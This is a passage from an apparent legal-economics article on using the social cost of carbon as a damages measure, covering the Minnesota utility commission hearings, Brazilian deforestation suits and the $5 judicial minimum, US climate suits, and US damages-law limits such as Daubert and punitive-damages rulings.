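The commission set interim values in 1994 and then sent the question to Allan Klein, an administrative law judge, to take evidence and recommend a decision. He heard about 50 witnesses over 27 days on carbon dioxide and several other pollutants. In January 1997 the commission adopted a range of $0.30 to $3.10 per ton of carbon dioxide. It relied mainly on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and on one expert, Dr. Ciborowski, and it allowed for uncertainty by choosing a lower estimate of global damage and a higher discount rate.

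Coal interests and several utilities appealed, arguing that Ciborowski's evidence was too speculative. The Minnesota Court of Appeals agreed that the evidence included assumptions and speculation but upheld the values in May 1998. The court asked only whether the commission had explained its conclusion and whether that conclusion was reasonable on the record, so it did not decide whether $3.10 or any other value was correct.

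The commission had also argued that the challenge was premature because the commission had not yet used the values in a planning case. The court disagreed, since the law required utilities to use the values and the companies might lose their chance to object. Missouri and Louisiana later lost on a similar point in federal court, where no law required agencies to use the federal figure.

### The question, the burden of proof and the witnesses

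In October 2013 environmental groups asked the commission to replace its old values with the federal ones. Two state agencies agreed the following June, but the commission thought adopting the federal values without a hearing would be premature. In October 2014 it asked another administrative law judge, LauraSue Schlatter, whether the federal figure was "reasonable and the best available measure" of the cost of carbon dioxide and, if not, what measure had better support. It told the parties to estimate the damage from emissions, which ruled out using the cost of reducing them as a substitute.

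Schlatter's April 2016 report, the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of the Further Investigation into Environmental and Socioeconomic Costs*, sets out the rules she applied. Anyone who proposed a value or wanted to keep the 1997 values had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, as more likely than not) that their values were reasonable and the best available. Opponents only had to show that the supporting evidence was insufficient. This test was harder than the one the federal figure had faced in *Zero Zone*, where the Department of Energy could win even if another value had equally good support.

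Nineteen experts gave evidence, mostly through three rounds of written testimony between June and September 2015. The carbon dioxide hearing then ran from September 24 to 30. The parties agreed to excuse five witnesses from attending, including Richard Tol, who developed the FUND model and had given written evidence for the coal company Peabody Energy. Schlatter admitted nearly all the evidence but struck one sentence about wildlife and a photograph of a thermometer above a charcoal grill.

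The table gives the main proposals for a ton emitted in 2020, except that Peabody's estimate is for 2015. Anne Smith's estimates are per metric ton, while the federal, Xcel and 1997 values are per short ton of 2,000 pounds, which is about 9 percent smaller. Most values are in 2014 or 2015 dollars.

| Party | Main witness on value | Proposal | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies | Michael Hanemann | Federal averages | $12.30, $43.06, $63.56 |
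| Environmental groups | Stephen Polasky | Federal averages and 95th percentile | The same, plus $126.10 |
| Xcel Energy | Nicholas Martin | Middle of the federal model results | $12.33 to $41.80 |
| Three utilities and a group of industrial companies | Anne Smith | Keep the 1997 values, or else rerun the models | $0.44 to $4.64, or $1.62 to $5.14 |
| Peabody | Robert Mendelsohn | Zero or less, or else an altered DICE | $4 to $6 |

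Smith, an economist at the consulting firm NERA, used the same three models as the Interagency Working Group but got much lower values. She changed the discount rate, the final year of the calculation, the countries whose losses counted, and whether to price the last ton emitted, the first ton (one added to a world with no later emissions), or an average of the two. Her reported values ranged from $0.90 to $38.79 a ton, so an expert who accepted the models could still change the result by a factor of more than 40.

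Peabody argued that carbon dioxide was beneficial on balance, but its economists' results supported that only if the climate was unusually insensitive to it. Mendelsohn altered DICE so that warming did no net harm until it passed 1.5 or 2°C, and still found a cost of $4 to $6 a ton at the standard climate sensitivity of 3°C. Tol ran FUND on similar assumptions and found a benefit of about $18 a ton at a sensitivity of 1°C, but a cost of about $20 at 3°C. Peabody therefore had to show that climate sensitivity was low to justify a value of zero.

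### What the judge found

Peabody's scientists, including William Happer, Richard Lindzen and Roy Spencer, testified that climate models exaggerated warming. Schlatter found that Peabody had not proved a climate sensitivity of 1 or 1.5°C, and that the UN panel's ranges were more accurate because they drew on a broad body of peer-reviewed work.

The written exchanges exposed some weak evidence. Peabody's witness Roger Bezdek quoted a forestry paper as saying that global warming had stopped. Kevin Gurney, a carbon-cycle scientist testifying for the state agencies, checked the paper and reported that it contained no such statement. Polasky challenged Peabody on discounting by citing a 2008 review in which Tol, one of Peabody's own witnesses, had found that only two of 39 studies used a rate above 5 percent.

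Schlatter accepted all three federal discount rates. She found good support for 3 and 5 percent, and thought 2.5 percent reasonable because the harm would last for generations and future interest rates were uncertain. She rejected the industrial group's 7 percent, which reflected what utilities pay for capital, because it brought in the cost of controlling emissions.

She also rejected the Ramsey rule, partly because it treats society as one person who lives forever and partly because the version before her started with a high discount rate that fell over time. The second reason is weak, because a falling rate gives losses far in the future more weight than a constant rate with the same starting point. Her real objection was to the high starting rate. The EPA later used the Ramsey rule to reach a much higher social cost of carbon.

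Schlatter relied mostly on legal grounds in deciding to count harm worldwide. The industrial group's economist, Ted Gayer, had calculated that counting only harm in Minnesota would reduce even the highest federal value to about $0.37 a ton. Schlatter held that the statute and the commission's instruction to measure damage required her to count harm wherever the emissions caused it. She also kept the federal practice of pricing the last ton, because each ton adds to the effect of those already in the air and those still to come.

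Schlatter had more difficulty choosing the final year of the calculation. At a 3 percent discount rate, about half the federal figure came from harm after 2100, but the emissions scenarios behind it had been peer reviewed only up to that year. The Interagency Working Group had extended them to 2300 itself. Schlatter thought the best evidence stopped at 2100 but was certain that the harm continued, so she recommended ending the calculation at 2200. She admitted that the evidence for 2200 was no better than the evidence for 2300. Her recommendation was a compromise between two risks of error, and no witness had shown that 2200 was the right place to stop.

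The 95th-percentile value failed for lack of proof. Its supporters said it stood in for catastrophic harm that the models left out. Schlatter agreed that the federal figure probably understated damage and represented tipping points poorly, but she found no specific evidence that the 95th percentile measured the omitted harm. The supporters had the burden of proof, so although she considered the risk real, it added nothing to the figure beyond what the averages already included. Someone offering a catastrophe figure under the same rules would have to show how the risk leads to that particular number.

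Xcel wanted to remove more of the tail. Its consultants obtained the federal models' raw results, which ran from a benefit of $9 a ton at the 1st percentile to a cost of more than $600 at the 99th. Xcel considered that range useless for planning, so it took the 25th and 75th percentiles at each discount rate and averaged each percentile across the three rates. The final range covered only about 38 percent of the model results for 2020.

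The environmental groups compared this to pricing home insurance using the median loss. If a house has a 5 percent chance of serious damage, the median loss is zero, and so are the 25th and 75th percentile losses, however much the damage would cost. Schlatter agreed that Xcel had unreasonably ignored the size of the worst outcomes. She also found no theoretical or practical support for averaging across discount rates, although she praised Xcel for looking for a compromise.

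She recommended the three federal averages, recalculated to 2200, even though she had found the federal figure too low. William Rom, a physician who testified for a doctors' group, said that it left out at least $930 billion of harm to health in 2100 alone, and she gave his evidence considerable weight. But nobody had proposed a value that included the missing harm, and the federal figure only had to be the best available. That standard suits a planning tool that regulators can update, but it would leave a claimant in a damages case undercompensated.

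Schlatter and Klein also disagreed about what to do when the evidence was uncertain. Klein had recommended low values in 1996, reasoning that charging too much was as bad as charging too little and that a price more than twice the true harm could be worse than no price. If the true harm is $10 a ton, a price of $25 is off by $15, while a price of zero is off by only $10. Schlatter replied that Klein had not explained why the two errors were equally serious, and urged the commission to be cautious about the well-being of future generations as well as about cost. Neither position is a finding of fact, so better evidence about carbon dioxide would not have settled the disagreement.

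### How the commission reached its range

The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission heard oral argument in July 2017 and voted on July 27. It issued its written decision, *Order Updating Environmental Cost Values* (2018), on January 3, 2018. The order accepted most of Schlatter's findings but departed from her on two points. It agreed with her on counting worldwide harm and on valuing the last ton emitted, and it also rejected the 95th percentile, the 7 percent discount rate and Xcel's averaging.

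The commission dropped the lowest discount rate, 2.5 percent, because it thought the record supported that rate less strongly than 3 and 5 percent, which it had also used in 1997. This lowered the top of the range substantially, since the federal value at 2.5 percent was $63.56.

The other was the year 2200. No party had wanted it, and using it would have meant altering and rerunning all three models, both then and for every update. The commission used both 2100 and 2300 instead. It conceded that the projections to 2300 were less reliable, but doubted that they were less reliable than assuming no harm after 2100. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly about leaving emissions unpriced. Cost of Carbon's *Minnesota PUC Requires SCC Use for Utilities* still criticizes the use of 2100 at the low end, arguing that uncertainty is no reason to shorten the calculation.

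The commission got the bottom of its range by combining the shorter period with the 5 percent rate, and the top by combining the longer period with the 3 percent rate. For emissions in 2020, the range was $9.05 to $42.46 per short ton in 2015 dollars, or about $10 to $47 per metric ton. Some accounts of the vote give the top as $43.06, which is the original federal value at 3 percent. The $42.46 in the written order comes from model runs that the utilities filed a week after the vote.

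The hearing therefore settled whether emissions do net harm, whose losses count and which ton to price. It only narrowed the choices for the discount rate and the length of the calculation. The commission described these two as policy judgments with no single correct answer, and it preferred to see the effect of each discount rate separately.

More than four years passed between the environmental groups' request and the written order. In that time the federal government disbanded the Interagency Working Group and withdrew its documents. The industrial group argued that no one was left to update the federal figure, but Minnesota adopted a range based on it. Later in January 2018, the industrial group asked the commission to reconsider.

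### The 2023 law and the limits of the example

The legislature replaced the range in February 2023. Cost of Carbon's *Minnesota Law Requires Public Utilities Commission to Use EPA’s Updated SC-GHG Values* reports that the law required the commission to apply the EPA's draft estimates and then adopt the final ones. The law also specified worldwide harm, the EPA's time period and discount rates from 2.5 down to 1.5 percent. The commission had earlier rejected the highest of these rates, 2.5 percent, as too poorly supported for the low end of its own range.

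The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *MCEA scores important wins for more climate-conscious energy-planning* puts the bottom of the new range at $125 a ton, more than twice the top of the old one. The center had been a party to the hearing and had lobbied for the law. With one bill, legislators secured the higher values that the center's lawyers had failed to win through years of testimony, and they did not need to find that the evidence at the hearing had supported those values.

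The law also allows increases more readily than decreases. The commission must adopt estimates from the Interagency Working Group or a successor if they are higher than its own, but there is no matching rule for lower estimates. The statute has no provision for what happens if the EPA withdraws its report, as it did in March 2025, and the 2025 edition still requires the use of the EPA's values.

Schlatter recognized that Minnesota was using the federal figure for a purpose it was not designed for. Federal agencies had used it to evaluate their own rules, while Minnesota would make private companies use it in cases that affected their business. She thought the hearing had resolved this problem by giving those companies a full chance to challenge the figure. Her reasoning gives some support for using a disputed figure against a private party, provided the party can contest it first.

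In Minnesota, these values affect which plants a utility proposes and which ones the commission approves, alongside reliability, customers' bills and other considerations. Nobody pays damages based on them, so a utility with a coal plant does not owe $42.46 for each ton it emits. The commission noted that the values do not change what a plant costs to run. Utilities must also show at least one plan that ignores environmental costs, so the commission can see how much difference the values make.

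A range is often enough for choices like these, as in Prest's equipment example. But a court setting damages would have to pick one amount within the range, and the order gives no method for doing that.

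## Damages claims that use the social cost of carbon

Since 2019, public agencies in Brazil have sued for damages based on the social cost of carbon, mostly over illegal clearing of the Amazon rainforest, and judges have had to pick a single amount. Under Brazilian law, the agencies must prove that the defendant's activity caused the damage but not that the defendant was at fault, so more of the argument can be about the amount.

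### Hectares, tons and euros

The basic calculation multiplies the area cleared by the tons of carbon each hectare of forest held and by a price per ton. Forest scientists count tons of carbon, but economists usually price tons of carbon dioxide, so the calculation also needs a conversion. Each ton of carbon becomes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide when it combines with oxygen.

The best-known claim is against Dirceu Kruger, a rancher who used chainsaws and fire to clear about 5,600 hectares of public land for cattle pasture in the Brazilian state of Amazonas. The attorney general's office sued him in September 2023 on behalf of IBAMA, the federal environmental agency. The federal environmental court in Manaus, the 7ª Vara Federal Ambiental e Agrária da SJAM, described the agency's calculation in an order that November. IBAMA multiplied 5,600 hectares by 161 tons of carbon a hectare to get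 901,600 tons. It priced each ton at €60, or R$324 (about $65), and asked for R$292,118,400 (about $59 million).

The €60 is a price for a ton of carbon dioxide, but IBAMA applied it to tons of carbon, so it in effect asked for about €16 per ton of carbon dioxide. Kruger's 901,600 tons of carbon equal about 3.3 million tons of carbon dioxide, and at €60 per ton the claim would have exceeded R$1 billion. The table shows the result with and without the conversion, at Brazil's recommended minimum price, the price in the claim and the EPA's 2023 estimate.

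| Price per ton | 901,600 tons, as claimed | 3.3 million tons, after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4.5 million | $16.5 million |
| $65 | $59 million | $215 million |
| $190 | $171 million | $629 million |

The conversion matters more than the choice between $65 and $190. Unlike the choice of discount rate, it is simple chemistry that either side's expert could have settled in a minute.

According to the legal blog Eye on ESG, the clearing took place between 2003 and 2016. IBAMA used the same price for every ton, whereas the US federal estimates vary with the year of emission. It also asked for interest and an inflation adjustment from the date of the damage.

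The €60 that IBAMA described as a conservative OECD estimate of the social cost of carbon probably measures what it costs to cut emissions, not the harm they do. In a later case, the Manaus court linked the number to an OECD report called *Effective Carbon Rates*, and quoted an article by Gabriel Wedy and Ramiro Peres on where the report's price comes from. They explain that it reflects the cost of meeting emission targets, which economists call a shadow price. Minnesota's commission had excluded such costs from its hearing because they don't measure the harm from emissions.

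### What the court ordered in July 2024

The Manaus court first told IBAMA to rewrite its complaint. Besides the R$292 million, the agency wanted ecological compensation, payment for harm during the forest's recovery, Kruger's profits, and money for disaster funds. It had not explained how to calculate most of these. Kruger already faced at least six civil suits and several criminal cases over clearing on public land. The judge worried that Kruger might pay twice for the same damage and that he could not defend himself against such vague demands.

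IBAMA filed a clarification in January 2024, and the court ruled on its urgent requests in July. JUMA's *IBAMA vs. Dirceu Kruger (Illegal deforestation in the Amazon and climate damage)*, an entry in a Brazilian university's database of climate cases, lists the results. The court froze up to R$292,118,400 of Kruger's assets, cut him off from official credit and tax benefits, and barred him from trading cattle or acquiring chainsaws. It also gave him 90 days to present a project for carbon sinks, such as new forest, to make up for 901,600 tons of carbon, less any regrowth he could prove. It let claims go forward for the sinks and related environmental measures, for the social cost of carbon, and for his illegal profits.

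A freeze keeps money available in case the defendant loses. It did not settle whether Kruger owes R$292 million or whether €60 is the right price. JUMA lists the case as pending and shows no decision after July 2024. The Guardian's *Brazilian rancher ordered to pay $50m for damage to Amazon* (2024) presented the freeze as an order to pay in its headline, although the article described frozen assets. A Gazeta do Acre's *Pecuarista tem R$ 292 milhões em bens bloqueados após crime ambiental* (2024) more accurately reported in its headline that a rancher had R$292 million in assets blocked.

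The remaining claims may still overlap. If new forest eventually takes up all 901,600 tons, much of the later harm from those tons will not happen, and charging Kruger their full social cost would make him pay for harm that his replanting prevented. Brazilian courts usually answer that replanting leaves some damage uncompensated, including the harm done while the trees grow. That justifies a payment on top of the replanting, but not necessarily one that covers every ton at its full social cost.

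### The timber suits

IBAMA had tried the method earlier, in nine suits filed in 2019 against companies it accused of storing illegal timber. Nobody had mapped the clearing in these cases, so the agency had to estimate it from the wood.

Inspectors found 3,360 cubic meters of sawn timber without a valid license at the company Floresta Verde, in the state of Pará. The court, the Vara Federal Cível e Criminal da SSJ de Itaituba-PA (2020), followed the inspecting agency's calculation. Under official conversion rules, a cubic meter of logs yields 0.35 cubic meters of sawn timber, so the company's stock had required about 9,600 cubic meters of logs. At 100 cubic meters of logs per hectare, that corresponds to 96 hectares of cleared forest.

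The Climate Litigation Database's *Federal Environment Agency (“IBAMA”) v. Indústria, Comércio e Exportação de Madeiras Floresta* gives IBAMA's estimate of the emissions as 35,232 tons of carbon. That is exactly 367 tons a hectare, or 100 tons of carbon converted to carbon dioxide. IBAMA therefore seems to have made the conversion in 2019 but left it out of its claim against Kruger four years later. It asked Floresta Verde for R$9.3 million, or about R$97,000 a hectare, and Kruger for R$52,000 a hectare.

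The company argued that inspectors had counted firewood and offcuts as timber, measured loose stacks as if they were solid, and misread 1,050 cubic meters as 10,500. It also argued that nobody could trace a share of climate damage to one company. The judge, Sandra Maria Correia da Silva, presumed the official measurements were true and gave little weight to the company's technical report. The company had offered no further evidence when the court asked for it.

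The judge agreed that Floresta Verde should pay the social cost of carbon, but not R$9.3 million. IBAMA had relied on international studies and projections, and had filed no technical report on the climate effects of these emissions and their cost to society. She considered the seriousness of the damage and the company's size and degree of fault, and awarded R$1 million, which she thought was enough to condemn the conduct.

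The award works out to about R$28 a ton, but she did not derive it from a price per ton. Fault and the defendant's size do not affect how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide does. They are closer to the considerations behind punitive damages, although she called the award the social cost of carbon. Her objection that evidence was missing is also hard to answer as she framed it. No expert can identify the particular damage that 35,232 tons will do, and economists estimate such damage using the international studies she found too general.

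After the court converted the company's duty to replant into a duty to pay, the company challenged enforcement.

Another of the nine suits, against the company Madeira Nova Aliança, shows how judges' attitudes changed. JUMA's *IBAMA vs. Madeira Nova Aliança (Timber deposit in Placas and climate damage)* reports that in 2019 the court froze some of the company's assets but refused to count the carbon claim toward the amount, because it thought the claim lacked technical support and looked disproportionate. The company argued that the suit belonged in another court, that the state of Pará should also be a party, and that nobody had shown it caused the damage. In October 2024, when Brazil's judges already had official guidance on the subject, the court ordered the company to submit a plan to restore 30 hectares and to pay R$327,201 in other damages, but did not rule on the carbon claim.

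### The National Council of Justice's $5 minimum

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which issues rules and guidelines for the country's courts, told judges in 2021 to consider the effect on the global climate when they rule on environmental damage. A CNJ working group of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers then spent almost two years on how to measure that effect. The *Protocolo para Julgamento de Ações Ambientais* (CNJ, 2024) presents the result.

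A judge enters the boundaries of the cleared area into an online calculator, which estimates how much carbon the vegetation held in the year before the clearing. The judge multiplies this by 3.67 to convert it to carbon dioxide, then by a price per ton. In the protocol's example, 500 hectares of Amazon forest held 99,792 tons of carbon, equivalent to 366,237 tons of carbon dioxide. At $5 a ton, a defendant who cleared it all would owe about $1.8 million.

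The protocol uses a different formula for fires because a fire usually burns only part of the vegetation. For tropical forest, it assumes that 32 percent burns. A fire across the same 500 hectares would release the equivalent of about 50,000 tons of carbon dioxide, and the defendant would owe roughly $250,000. If someone felled a forest and then burned it, as Kruger did, the outcome of the case could depend on which formula the court applies.

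The working group considered carbon market prices, a shadow price and the social cost of carbon. Market prices were unsuitable because they reflect supply and demand. In 2023, forest credits in the voluntary market sold for $5 to $50 a ton, and prices in government-run markets ranged from $1 to $100. A shadow price would reflect the cost to Brazil of meeting its climate targets, but the country had no official path for meeting them, and estimates varied widely. Only the social cost of carbon measures damage, though the group noted that economists disagree about how to calculate it.

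Rafaela Santos Martins da Rosa, a federal judge who helped lead the group, said in Dialogue Earth's *Brazilian courts have begun accounting for climate damage* that the group had found it difficult to agree on a price. It wanted to use the social cost of carbon, but no Brazilian authority had set one. It settled on a minimum of $5 per ton of carbon dioxide, taken from the Amazon Fund, which collects donations to reduce deforestation. Judges should use a higher price if the government adopts one.

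The number was never an estimate of damage. In the article that the Manaus court quoted, Wedy and Peres trace it to the fund's first round of donations, which began in 2008 and covered emissions avoided in 2006. They argue that no comprehensive study supported it and that a price for offsets will always be artificially low and unstable. They also acknowledge a difficulty with using the social cost of carbon instead, since official American values alone had ranged from $1 to $51. Peres belonged to the working group that later recommended the $5 minimum.

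The $5 minimum has some merit as a compromise. A court can be fairly confident that the true harm exceeds $5 a ton, even if it cannot say by how much, so a defendant who pays that amount has little reason to complain of being overcharged. But if the true figure is near the EPA's, most of the harm goes uncompensated. A minimum can also become the usual rate, because a claimant who asks for more has to prove the higher figure.

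Some companies use their own carbon prices when planning investments. The mining company Vale has used $50 a ton since 2020, and the bank Itaú used about R$28 in 2022. The protocol's working group did not decide whether a court should hold a company to its internal price when that price is above the minimum.

Under the CNJ's recommendation, courts "may" adopt the protocol, but they are not required to. Eye on ESG describes the minimum as advice to judges not to go below the Amazon Fund's current rate, and to use the new rate if the fund changes it.

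### Rulings since the guidance

Federal prosecutors have used the $5 price in 22 suits over clearing in Antimary, a public settlement in Amazonas that the government set aside for communities who live off the forest. In April 2025 a judge ordered one defendant to pay R$1,957,678, or about $352,000, for nearly 79,000 tons.

A court may award such a sum without having to resolve a dispute over the carbon figures or the price, as the Manaus court did in a later judgment against Carlos Eduardo de Oliveira Lima. He had registered himself as the holder of land in Antimary where satellite images showed 144.65 hectares of clearing. Officials could not find him to deliver the lawsuit, so a public defender argued the case for him and disputed whether he had caused the clearing. The court multiplied the area by 159.69 tons of carbon a hectare, converted the result to about 84,700 tons of carbon dioxide,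 and ordered him to pay R$2,100,102.

The judge, Mara Elisa Andrade, quoted the criticism of the $5 price at length but still applied the price. She gave three reasons: it was far below the OECD's €60, nobody had disputed it, and a Brazilian court cannot award more than the claimant requests. None of these reasons establishes that a ton does $5 of harm. The money goes to a public fund for restoring damaged environments, which avoids giving one claimant a windfall for harm spread across the world.

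In December 2025, the court hearing Madeira Nova Aliança's case (2ª Vara Federal Cível e Criminal da SSJ de Santarém-PA, 2025) accepted IBAMA's complaint that the 2024 judgment had ignored the CNJ's guidance. It ordered the company to pay the social cost of carbon, at no less than $5 a ton. But it declined to adopt IBAMA's price, which came from OECD work, and left the amount to a later stage in which both sides can present technical evidence. At 367 tons a hectare, the minimum comes to about $56,000. IBAMA originally claimed about R$3 million for carbon, roughly twelve times the minimum after currency conversion. Unless the parties settle, the court will have to weigh evidence about the price, which the Manaus court avoided doing in Lima's case.

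Da Rosa told Dialogue Earth that she knew of no judge who had refused to apply the protocol since its publication, but a judgment from August 2025 comes at least close to a refusal. IBAMA had sued a landowner's estate and heirs over 913 hectares in the municipality of Ulianópolis. Observatório do Clima, an environmental coalition, joined the case as an outside adviser and calculated R$23.2 million of climate damage at $5 a ton. The court refused to award this sum, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The coalition was not a party, and the court held that it could not take a value directly from a generic price per ton without full argument from both sides and expert evidence. It also found that the forest was growing back and that nobody had shown a direct causal link to the heirs.

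A claimant could fix the procedural defects by pleading the damage from the start and calling an expert, so the refusal is a weaker rejection of the method than it sounds. But the refusal conflicts with the purpose of the protocol, which is to let judges decide cases without needing an expert on price every time.

In late 2024 federal prosecutors brought 193 suits against more than 600 people for a total of R$1.3 billion in environmental damage. Brasil de Fato reported a single claim for R$635 million over illegal cattle ranching in the Jamanxim National Forest. A nonprofit is also seeking climate damages for emissions from a coal power plant in Paraná that it says operated without the required licenses. The protocol covers only clearing and fire, so it has no method for such a case. Indonesian courts have also upheld claims for climate damage from forest clearing, fires and peatland destruction,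 according to Dialogue Earth.

### From tons to debts between countries

Economists have also used the social cost of carbon to estimate what whole countries' past emissions have cost others. In *Nature* in March 2026, Marshall Burke and colleagues cautioned that the harm an emitter has caused is not the same as the money it owes. The Brazilian suits avoid much of this difficulty because the clearing was illegal. Most of the world's emissions, however, were lawful. The company that sold the fuel, the driver who burned it and the government that allowed it could each be said to have caused them, and an estimate of the harm does not determine how much each should pay.

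In January 2026, Matthew Agarwala and Richard Tol reached very different results by using a much lower social cost of carbon and netting out the harms that countries do to one another. Suppose one country's emissions do $100 billion of harm to a second country, and the second's emissions do $70 billion of harm to the first. Netting replaces these two debts with a single debt of $30 billion, owed by the first country to the second. A lower social cost of carbon shrinks every debt in proportion, but netting can turn a debtor into a creditor. It also makes the result depend on how the model distributes damage between countries, which is among the least certain parts of the calculation, as the range of estimates for the American share showed.

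### American suits and climate superfund laws

American claimants have mostly avoided the social cost of carbon. More than two dozen states, cities and counties have sued oil companies over climate change, usually alleging that the companies misled the public about the danger of their products. Those seeking compensation generally ask for their own costs, such as the cost of repairing roads, controlling floods and protecting people from heat.

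In *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, local governments in Colorado want Suncor and ExxonMobil to pay a share of the governments' past and future climate change costs. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in May 2025. The companies then took it to the US Supreme Court, arguing that federal law bars states from awarding damages for the effects of worldwide emissions. That question comes before any dispute about how to calculate the damages.

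Claims like Boulder's are based on local losses that must be traced to the defendant, while the Brazilian claims use the defendant's emissions to calculate a worldwide loss. A county can use invoices to prove what it spent on a culvert, which is much easier than proving a social cost of carbon. But it must then show how much of that expense climate change caused, and how much of that share the defendant caused. A price per ton makes those two steps unnecessary because it applies the same average worldwide effect to every ton.

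Vermont and New York tried to avoid the problem of proof in 2024 by passing climate superfund laws, named after the federal program that charges polluters for cleaning up toxic waste. Both laws apply to fossil fuel companies whose products account for more than a billion tons of past emissions, and neither requires proof of fault. New York's law charges the companies a total of $75 billion over 25 years to help pay for adapting to climate change, divided according to their emissions. A company responsible for 2 percent of the covered emissions would owe $1.5 billion. Vermont's law instead requires the state treasurer to estimate the past and future costs of the covered emissions to the state and its residents.

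New York's legislature set the total that companies must pay, so the state can calculate each company's bill without estimating the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide. Vermont must estimate damage, but only damage within the state. Business groups and Republican-led states challenged the laws, and in May 2025 the Justice Department sued both states, arguing among other things that federal law prevents them from regulating emissions beyond their borders.

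### Whether any of the claims charge for catastrophe

No court in these cases has priced a catastrophe. The Amazon Fund's $5 is what donors paid for avoided emissions, so it includes no estimate of ordinary climate damage or tail risk. The €60 reflects the danger of extreme warming only indirectly, through climate targets that governments chose partly to avoid such warming. The American claims and laws are based on what governments have spent or expect to spend on local effects.

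A court that based damages on the EPA's average estimate of $190 per ton would make the defendant pay for the limited tail risk included in that average, whether or not the extreme outcomes occurred.

Even that award would differ from the one Weil proposes for AI. When a court prices a ton of carbon dioxide, the gas remains in the atmosphere and the catastrophe may still happen, so the award can count as compensation for future harm. After a near miss involving an AI system, the danger from that incident would already have passed.

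## What American damages law demands of a disputed value

American claimants have rarely asked a court to award damages per ton of emissions, so there is little direct evidence of how courts would treat a carbon price, let alone a price for catastrophe. But they have long experience with two other values that no market sets. Agencies routinely use an estimate of what a human life is worth, yet many judges have refused to let juries hear it. Estimates of what people would pay to protect places they may never visit rest on even weaker evidence, but they entered damages law because Congress allowed for them.

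### How a trial differs from the review of a rule

| | Review of a federal rule | Damages trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the figure | An agency, subject to a judge's review | Usually a jury |
| Test | Whether the choice was reasonable and reasonably explained | Whether the claimant's case is more likely than not to be right |
| Uncertain harm | The agency may count it and explain the uncertainty | The claimant cannot recover for speculative harm |
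| Expert evidence | Studies and comments in a written record | Witnesses whose methods the judge must first find reliable |
| Who receives the money | Nobody | The claimant |
| Whose harm counts | Potentially everyone's | Normally only the claimant's |

Suppose reputable economists have published estimates of $50, $120 and $190 a ton. An agency can adopt any of them if it answers the serious objections, and a judge who prefers another must still uphold the choice. But a claimant who asks for $190 has to persuade the jury that the harm was probably that large, much as anyone proposing a value in Minnesota had to prove it. A defendant facing damages would likely challenge the damage functions that the Seventh Circuit accepted in *Zero Zone*.

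The standard of proof also fits badly with expected loss. Under the traditional rule, someone exposed to a toxic chemical can recover for a future illness only if the illness is more likely than not. A person with a 30 percent chance of a $1 million illness has an expected loss of $300,000 but collects nothing for the illness, while a person with a 60 percent chance may collect the full $1 million. Some courts now award damages in proportion to the risk. Where the traditional rule applies, a plaintiff would recover nothing for a catastrophe figure that consists mostly of tail risk.

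In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson* (1931), the Supreme Court limited the rule against speculative damages to cases where it is uncertain whether the wrong caused any loss. If only the size of the loss is uncertain, a jury can make a reasonable estimate. This distinction helps a carbon claim, where the main dispute is over the size of the harm, but it hurts a claim based on a near miss with an AI system, where it may be unclear whether there was any loss at all.

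Before jurors hear an expert, the judge has to decide whether they may. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep out unreliable expert testimony. It suggested asking whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs and how widely the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets out the requirements. The version that took effect in December 2023, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces, makes the party offering an expert show that four things are more likely than not:

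- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), the reporter for the advisory committee on the rules of evidence recalls that the committee spent six years on the amendment. The standard of proof was not new, but some judges had overlooked it and left juries to deal with doubts about an expert's data that the judges should have resolved. One explanation from the committee's discussions, quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*, is that *Daubert* mentions the standard only in a footnote.

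A social cost of carbon would probably meet some of these requirements easily, since economists have published and reviewed the models for decades. But nobody can know the error rate of a forecast that runs to 2300, and a defendant could attack each module of a model separately. Even if the estimates passed the test, a jury might hear one qualified economist defend $5 a ton and another defend $190, because the judge does not have to decide which side's expert is right. Many tort suits would be in state court, where the rules on experts vary.

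The hardest problem is deciding whose harm counts. A farmer who sued over one ton of carbon dioxide could not collect $190 for it, because nearly all of the harm included in that figure falls on other people, many of them not yet born.

Punitive damages offer only a partial way around this. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged jurors to think about how many other smokers like her husband there had been in Oregon. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Philip Morris had no chance to show that some of those smokers knew the risks, and the jury could only guess how many victims there were and how badly they had suffered.

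Jurors may still consider the danger to the public when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was. Weil's proposal would have to rely on this, since nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might have killed would be outside the lawsuit. The danger to them could justify a larger award, but the ruling makes it risky to calculate that award by multiplying possible deaths by a price per life.

Potential harm to the claimant is easier to count. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme had put millions of dollars at stake. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times compensation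 would be constitutional. Utah's highest court had justified the award partly by estimating that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. This was a version of the old argument that a larger award should make up for the victims who never sue.

### The value of a statistical life

When agencies assess safety rules, they value each death avoided at an amount called the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure what any of them would accept in return for certain death.

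In the 1980s the economist Stanley Smith began using this kind of research in court to price an injured person's lost enjoyment of life, which lawyers call hedonic damages. The best-known ruling on his method is the Seventh Circuit's *Mercado v. Ahmed* (1992). A taxi had hit six-year-old Brian Mercado in Chicago. By the trial he had severe learning and emotional problems, which his mother blamed on the accident.

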